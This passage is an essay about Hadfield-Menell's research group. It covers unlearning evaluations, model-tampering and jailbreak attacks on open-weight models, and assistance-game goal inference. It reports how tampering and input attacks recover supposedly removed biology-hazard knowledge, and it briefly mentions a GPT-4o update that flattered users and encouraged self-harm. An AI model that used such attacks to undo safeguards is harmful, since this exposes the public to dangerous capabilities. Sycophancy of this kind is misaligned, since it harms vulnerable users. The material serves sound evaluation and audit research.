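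Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about newer methods. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge rather than remove it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that some methods hold up better against retraining on the forgotten subject, and others against retraining on something unrelated. A method's ranking can therefore depend on the test. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring each method on the highest accuracy achieved by any of several jailbreaks.

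### Tampering tests and open-weight models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison. It covers eight unlearning methods and nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Of the 11 attacks, five changed only the model's input and six tampered with its activations or parameters. Every unlearning method failed against at least one attack. The table gives accuracy on questions about potentially dangerous biology for the original Llama 3 8B and four of the methods.

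| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting had the best overall score for removing biology knowledge while keeping other abilities. An auditor who could only query the model would have found almost none of that knowledge, yet tampering brought back nearly all of the lost accuracy. This directly supports the group's earlier case for white-box audits. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, was the only one of the eight methods to keep accuracy below 50%, but it left a model that often struggled to write fluently.

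The comparison also weakens the case for LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT made RMU, another unlearning method, more resistant to retraining. Here RMU did worse with LAT than without it, both before and after the attacks. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and Che and colleagues chose the version of each method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability. But LAT's benefit evidently depends on the set-up. Both LAT papers also describe the method as hard to tune.

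Tampering results also helped to predict how a model would respond to input attacks it had not been trained against. Models vulnerable to several of the tampering attacks tended to be vulnerable to the input attacks too, and retraining generally recovered more than the best input attack did. An auditor can therefore use tampering to make a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might bring out. The estimate is uncertain because the experiments used five known input attacks to represent all unknown ones. Even a model that withstands all 11 attacks may fail against another.

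Tampering is an ordinary risk for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Che and colleagues note that Meta reported no tampering tests before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, explains that the usual protections fail because users can switch off any separate filter that comes with the model, and the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

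Casper and colleagues state that further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this require a lot of training and data. They consider it promising to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, since a model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. Filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. One filtering method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

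Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field. It works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. In cybersecurity it may not be clear what to remove, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A determined user who has the missing material can also train the model on it later. Filtering still has an advantage over unlearning, because that user must supply the knowledge rather than just uncover it.

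### Assistance games with language models

Meanwhile, Hadfield-Menell returned to his original question of how a machine should learn what a person wants. Inverse reward design and CIRL needed a designer to specify the possible goals in advance, and a machine with missing features could become confidently wrong. A language model can instead write new goals in ordinary words during a conversation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses this ability, called GOOD ("Goals from Open-ended Dialogue").

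In one example from the paper, a user asks for something sweet, and GOOD compares two possible goals, "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", with an "unspecified" option. A language model plays a person with each goal in turn, then a person with no stated goal, to measure how likely each would be to use the user's words. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the three options. If the likelihoods are 0.08 for cocoa, 0.01 for noodles and 0.03 for the unspecified option, and all three were equally probable beforehand, cocoa now has a probability of 0.08/0.12, or 67%, and the system can act on that goal.

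If the user instead asks for something refreshing, neither goal explains the words well. The likelihoods might be 0.005 for cocoa, 0.005 for noodles and 0.04 for the unspecified option, which then has a probability of 80%. This suggests that the right goal is not on the list, so GOOD prompts the language model to propose more. The early models lacked this step. In the 2017 obedience study, a machine could detect that it probably lacked features, but it could only keep following orders.

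Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a robot simulator, with a language model playing the user. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version without the probability calculation. But the raters saw no significant improvement over a simpler system, in which a language model chose actions from the whole conversation without keeping a list of goals, so tracking uncertainty explicitly had no clear advantage at this stage.

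Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) then gave the approach a formal basis in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. They defined "open-universe assistance games", which replace CIRL's fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The reward is the number of current goals the outcome satisfies. They argue that language-model agents often settle on a confident guess about the user early in a conversation and then fail to recover, and that assistance games were designed to analyse this kind of failure.

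Their running example is a shopping agent whose user starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and adds "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. The new version of GOOD works through such a conversation in rounds:

1. A language model proposes several lists of what the user might want. One might include butter and milk, and another plant-based substitutes.
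2. It compares pairs of lists and judges which fits the conversation better. Wins and losses give each list an estimated success rate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The agent acts on lists that pass a threshold on both. With the paper's settings, three wins and no losses are enough, but two wins are not.
4. If the lists with and without dairy both fall short, the agent can ask about dairy before it buys anything. The answer changes the lists, and the next round begins.

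A simpler version skips the tournament and asks the language model to pick the likeliest list.

This time the human ratings were better. The comparison system again worked from the full conversation without a list of goals.

| What people rated | Full conversation only | GOOD, tournament | GOOD, simple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping carts | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| Robot's actions | 44% | 63% | 62% |
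| Shopping conversations | 69% | 76% | 72% |
| Robot conversations | 67% | 87% | 89% |

These ratings come from three runs per method with GPT-4.1-mini. The main experiments added programming tasks, used newer models in most configurations, and relied on language models as judges. To justify this use of judges, Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model scores. Both figures can be reproduced from the average scores of only three methods, so they are weak evidence that the judges are reliable. In the robot tasks, people rated the two versions of GOOD almost equally, while the model judge's scores were 76% and 48%.

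The main finding is also modest. In each domain, at least one of seven GOOD configurations matched or beat the comparison systems on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost. Some of the advantage could come from picking the best configuration afterwards. The simulated users also had instructions not to reveal their preferences too quickly, which favours a system that asks good questions.

In a smaller test of 30 multiple-choice questions, the tournament always found the right answer when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, no better than asking the model the question. Missing features are therefore still a problem even though the machine can now add goals to its list, because better inference helps only if the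 right goal is on that list.

GOOD learns only from what people say, whereas the machine in CIRL learned from what they did. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a system that learns from both and asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption.

### Whether assistance games matter to modern AI

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and others, keeps the original kind of assistance game, in which nature draws the goal from a fixed distribution, and tries to solve it on a far larger scale. Its environment has about 10^400 possible reward settings, too many to consider one by one. The approach combines methods that computers have used to master games with models of how people behave. The assistant learns to help by playing the assistance game, whereas GOOD gives instructions to language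 models that developers trained in other ways.

The case against the theory's relevance is that developers built useful assistants without it, using large-scale training and human feedback. According to Ma and colleagues, nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. A capable model may already infer what its user wants from the conversation, as the first evaluation of GOOD suggests. The theory's guarantees also don't apply to GOOD. Ma and colleagues make "no claims of optimality or convergence", and an agent that follows prompts about uncertainty is not the expected-utility maximiser assumed in the off-switch theorem.

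Defenders of assistance games can reply that the theory identifies a real fault in today's agents, which act on early guesses when they should ask. The second evaluation offers some support, since people preferred agents that kept track of possible goals. That makes assistance games a useful guide to designing agents, but it is not yet a reason to think they are necessary. A stronger test with real users would fix one configuration of GOOD in advance and compare it against the best available model reading the full conversation.

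## What Hadfield-Menell has said about the reasons

Hadfield-Menell gave long interviews in 2018, 2019 and 2021 and spoke on a public panel in 2024. Since then he has described his work in a funder's profile and on his own website. He does not say in any of these statements that he changed direction, but he does explain what he thought assistance games were for, where they fell short and what else he thought AI needed. His group's publications are a partial check on those explanations.

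### Early doubts, 2018 and 2019

In April 2018 Hadfield-Menell was in the fifth year of his doctorate, and his three best-known papers were already out. He was the first guest on a Future of Life Institute podcast series about alignment, in the episode *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). When the host asked about the main obstacles, he began with the difficulty of inferring preferences on a large scale. A designer can build a machine that keeps an explicit estimate of what a person wants. Researchers can try to prove theorems about such a machine, but it is very hard to build and get working. A designer can instead train a system that forms its own picture of people's goals because doing so helps it succeed. He found it easier to imagine this second kind working at scale, but much harder to see how anyone could be confident that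 it was aligned. Language models are closer to the second kind, although he was not talking about them.

Hadfield-Menell also found it hard to define alignment for a machine that makes mistakes. Suppose a chess assistant suggests bad moves 90% of the time. Most people would not call it aligned with the player. If they first hear that it searches for a win using the correct test for checkmate, and fails only because it cannot look far enough ahead, they usually call it aligned but stupid. But if someone had chosen its method of comparing unfinished positions in order to mislead the player, Hadfield-Menell would probably not call it aligned, even though its checkmate test would still be correct. The example suggests a reason to test systems, since a machine can have the right goal and still do harm.

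Two other opinions from that interview are relevant to his later work. He doubted that designers should aim for a perfectly rational agent, because a less ambitious design might be much more reliable. He also saw little separation between present and future safety problems. He thought YouTube's recommendation of radical videos and a fatal crash involving an Uber car were the best available evidence about what might go wrong with advanced AI. So he considered deployed systems part of AI safety well before his group tested language models.

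By January 2019 he had spent years struggling to explain what CIRL was for. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), recorded at a conference in Puerto Rico, he presented it as a new definition of rationality, based on how well a person and a machine together achieve the person's goal rather than how well the machine achieves its own. He called it "not an accurate model of the world," partly because it assumes that preferences are fixed. Its purpose was to replace the real problem with a related one that researchers could make progress on.

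He also wanted the theory to describe what engineers do. An engineer writes an objective, watches how the system behaves, changes the objective or the algorithm, and runs it again. Researchers tend to count only the final optimisation as AI, while graduate students pass the other steps on to each other as unwritten know-how. CIRL was an attempt to include those other steps in the mathematics.

### On the way to MIT, 2021

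In his AXRP interview, published just before he started at MIT, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as "first and foremost" an analytical tool, useful for identifying risks and promising research. Designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game, he said, "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own". (X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He thought that a machine powerful enough to be that dangerous would have to track its uncertainty about human goals, and that existing methods of Bayesian inference were too weak for this. He concluded that researchers should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty, especially about what people value. He still expected the assistance-game approach to make ordinary systems better.

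He also expanded on his doubts about rational agents. He suggested that AI researchers had concentrated on achieving goals because that was what machines were worst at in the 1960s and 1970s. He expected that at least as much of a safe system's design would go into managing goals as into achieving them.

Hadfield-Menell's practical advice to engineers was to look for behaviour they dislike but do not yet measure, devise a measurement, and use it to improve the system. In an interview with Imbue from about the same time, he said he taught students to read through some of the failures after each experiment, count how often each kind occurs, turn what they find into new measurements, and repeat the process. He gave clickbait as an example of the same process at a company. Recommender systems rewarded clicks, which encouraged misleading headlines. Staff had to notice the pattern, name it, and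 find a way to measure it, such as how quickly readers came back after clicking. In the terms of his theory, clickbait was a missing feature that people discovered only after the system was in use.

Much of the Imbue interview is about normative information. A platform may record billions of clicks and use them to predict what people will do. But treating a click as a good outcome might be a single decision, and more clicks cannot show whether that decision was right. Hadfield-Menell proposed paying people for better data about what they value. He saw the same imbalance in language models, which learned to reproduce text with little guidance about what was good or bad. That criticism applies best to models that had not been trained with RLHF. GOOD later used language models to suggest what a user might want, so the models had evidently learned a good deal about human goals.

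He was already worried about how little outsiders could see. He told Imbue that researchers inside companies were unlikely to publish what they learned about manipulation by recommender systems, and that the people who controlled the data had strong incentives "to look the other way". He proposed a market in measurements. For instance, a civil rights group could maintain a measure of hate speech, and users could choose whether to apply it to their feeds. The platform would limit which measures were available.

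Asked on the AXRP podcast how his own research might do harm, Hadfield-Menell said mainly that it could strengthen people who already hold power over others. Aligning a system with one person helps that person get whatever they want, and he called the technology about as "dual use" as any could be. If Facebook became good at aligning its systems with itself while society failed to align Facebook, he said, the result could be bad for everyone else. He suggested that very powerful systems might need methods that can align them only with groups.

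Hadfield-Menell put this worry in mathematical form in *You can't have AI safety without inclusion*, an undated abstract for a University of Toronto seminar. He reinterpreted the theorem about incomplete proxies so that the attributes are different people's ideas of value. If the four attributes in the earlier recommender example were the welfare of four people, and the proxy counted only two of them, the machine would leave the other two with nothing. He concluded that technology for aligning an agent with one person or organisation is dangerous, and called for decentralised ways to learn and specify values. The argument applies only where the theorem's conditions hold.

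Just before his move to MIT, Hadfield-Menell still had more theoretical work on assistance games in mind as his next step. He told AXRP he was most excited about extending CIRL to account for the effort people spend on thinking. A person need not think hard about a click that leads to one bad article, but the click deserves more thought if it also decides what they will see for months. The machine may have to convince them of that before it can learn what they really want.

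### Talks and a panel, 2023 and 2024

Hadfield-Menell continued to study human preferences while the group worked on audits and attacks. In *Preference Learning in Alignment* (December 2023), he argued that standard reward models leave out part of what determines people's ratings. For example, ratings of summaries depend on the summaries' quality and also on facts about the raters that are not available to the reward model, which a developer may overlook. He proposed treating the reward model's score as an average over this hidden context. In July 2024, he gave an invited talk at a workshop on models of human feedback at the machine learning conference ICML (2024).

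His fullest account of the group's newer work comes from a panel on AI safety at MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that houses the group. The transcript is undated, but the speakers mention the recent veto of California's SB 1047 and a space probe that had just left for a moon of Jupiter, which suggests autumn 2024. He introduced the group as working on "downside risks" and on technology that helps achieve policy goals, and he listed preference learning and Bayesian methods alongside adversarial settings, interpretability and the design of safe agents. He spoke of his interest in alignment as continuous since 2014.

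Several of his comments concern who controls AI and who pays for it:

- He regretted that the safety community "very quickly" turned against open models and did little to make sharing them safer. Recent work on resistance to tampering had gone better than he had hoped. He credited it to the Center for AI Safety, so he probably meant TAR, the method that his group later found to resist attacks at the expense of fluent writing.
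- Schools and teachers bear the cost of cheating with AI, and the victims of fake pornographic images bear the cost of those. Society may decide that developers should not pay, he said, but it then has to decide who should. At present the costs fall on whoever happens to be harmed.
- He thought that some liability for developers was probably necessary, in addition to liability for people who misuse a model. Otherwise a company might not adopt a safety measure that added 10% to the cost of training.

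To explain the incentives, he cited a 2022 paper he wrote with Rui-Jie Yew. A developer who suspects a problem can try to fix it before release, or wait and fix only what other people find. Under many reasonable assumptions, the developer does better by waiting. For example, suppose a fix costs $10 million before release and the developer will lose $20 million if outsiders discover the problem. If the chance of discovery is one in four, waiting costs $5 million on average. If better audits raise the chance to three in four, waiting costs $15 million on average, and the developer does better by fixing the problem first. This reason for wanting audits follows directly from his theory of incentives.

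He accepted that auditors would not always get the access they wanted and would need methods that work with different amounts of it. He also argued that secure rooms can protect auditors as well as the developer, because if everyone wipes the records afterwards, the auditors' techniques stay secret too and companies find it harder to prepare for the tests.

When the moderator asked about the hardest technical problem, Hadfield-Menell chose uncertainty about what is missing from the data, as with the robot that has never seen lava. He returned to this problem after an audience member described a phone whose face recognition sometimes failed and asked about bias against people with black skin. He replied that developers decide what to measure and may never come across a problem that does not affect people like them. He said that developers, like AI systems, face the question of how to find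 what they have missed. He thus connects the old theory to the new work himself, treating a missing feature and a failure that no tester has found as versions of the same problem.

Hadfield-Menell comes closest to describing a change of mind in a remark about recommender systems. He had seen that they were misaligned and thought they needed technical tools. He found that the tools would help, but that "the big problem" was political, because it is very hard to persuade a platform even to measure something, and harder still to make it act on the result.

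He ended by saying that academics were not ambitious enough about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. They hardly touch it, although it may be the easiest place to change a model's behaviour reliably. He compared the problem to a space mission, where scientists negotiate what to put on one expensive probe so that it can answer many questions. AI researchers could plan shared training runs in the same way. The group later became interested in keeping dangerous material out of training data, which also concerns pre-training.

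### From 2025 to 2026

Hadfield-Menell explained his return to assistance games by saying that current agents "jump to conclusions" about what a user wants and act on them. He said this in *Humility by Design* (2025), a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, the foundation that funded the work. He added that realistic systems have to cope with goals that change during a conversation. In support, the profile describes people changing their minds in the team's experiments, but in the published tests of GOOD, language models simulated the users. He said the grant paid for students and computing and gave him the freedom to pursue "unconventional directions".

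Hadfield-Menell's descriptions of his interests have changed more than his account of the goal of his work. An undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, written while he was an assistant professor, covers learning values from observation, optimising uncertain objectives, oversight, and the consequences of incomplete goals, but not the internals of neural networks. His current website, which lists him as an associate professor, puts "interpreting and evaluating the internals of modern AI systems" first, followed by learning from human feedback and designing structures for oversight. He still defines alignment by the goals and values of users and society. The Algorithmic Alignment Group likewise says it works on concepts, algorithms and policies, and lists value learning first among its topics.

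### What the group published

The Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025. Stephen Casper, who joined as a doctoral student, is an author of 20.

| Year | Papers | With Casper | Subjects of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 4 | How recommender users' preferences change, contracts between AI agents, disclosure of harms |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | Recommendation platforms (2), game theory (2), copyright |
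| 2024 | 6 | 5 | Inferring goals from conversation |
| 2025 | 8 | 6 | Assistance games, learning diverse preferences |

Casper is an author of 11 of the 14 papers from 2024 and 2025, and the first author of six. The three papers without Casper all concern people's goals or preferences.

The list is probably incomplete. It has no papers from 2026, and the paper behind the 2023 talk on hidden context seems to be missing, so it may understate the work on preferences. It also covers the whole group, and counting its entries gives a short legal paper the same weight as a large experiment. Even so, a few missing papers would not remove the clear split in the last two years.

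### Four possible reasons

Hadfield-Menell stated the limits of the theory before the new work began. It is an inference that these limits led him to testing and audits. In 2021 he responded to them by proposing better uncertainty estimates and a richer version of CIRL, although no title on the group's list refers to that version. But the same limits also make testing more important. If designers cannot list everything people care about in advance, someone has to find the omissions afterwards, as he was already telling engineers to do. The later return also fits this explanation, because language models can now do part of the inference that he considered difficult in 2018.

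The arrival of deployed language models can explain only part of the move, and this explanation too is an inference. In 2022 Casper and Hadfield-Menell were already attacking neural networks to find their flaws, attacking agents trained by reinforcement learning, and surveying ways to interpret what networks have learned. Most of this work came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November that year. ChatGPT's success can explain why the group applied these methods to language models, but not why it started using the methods. Hadfield-Menell's interest in deployed systems went back at least to the YouTube and Uber examples of 2018.

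Hadfield-Menell comes closest to giving policy as his reason. He told the CSAIL audience that his group looks for technology to serve policy goals, and he explained why companies left to themselves may not fix their systems. It is less clear that demand from governments drew him in. His paper with Yew on harm disclosure is from 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a priority for legislators, and he said his lesson about politics came from his experience with recommender platforms.

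The interests of Hadfield-Menell's students, especially Casper's, best explain the timing and amount of the new work. This is again mostly an inference, though he told the panel that students and co-authors had largely led the paper on audits. The list includes adversarial and interpretability papers with Casper in every year, while the papers without him are closer to preferences, incentives and law. But authorship does not show who first suggested a project, and a supervisor chooses which students to take on. Casper also did not bring the group its interest in policy, since Yew and Hadfield-Menell wrote about disclosure and copyright without him.
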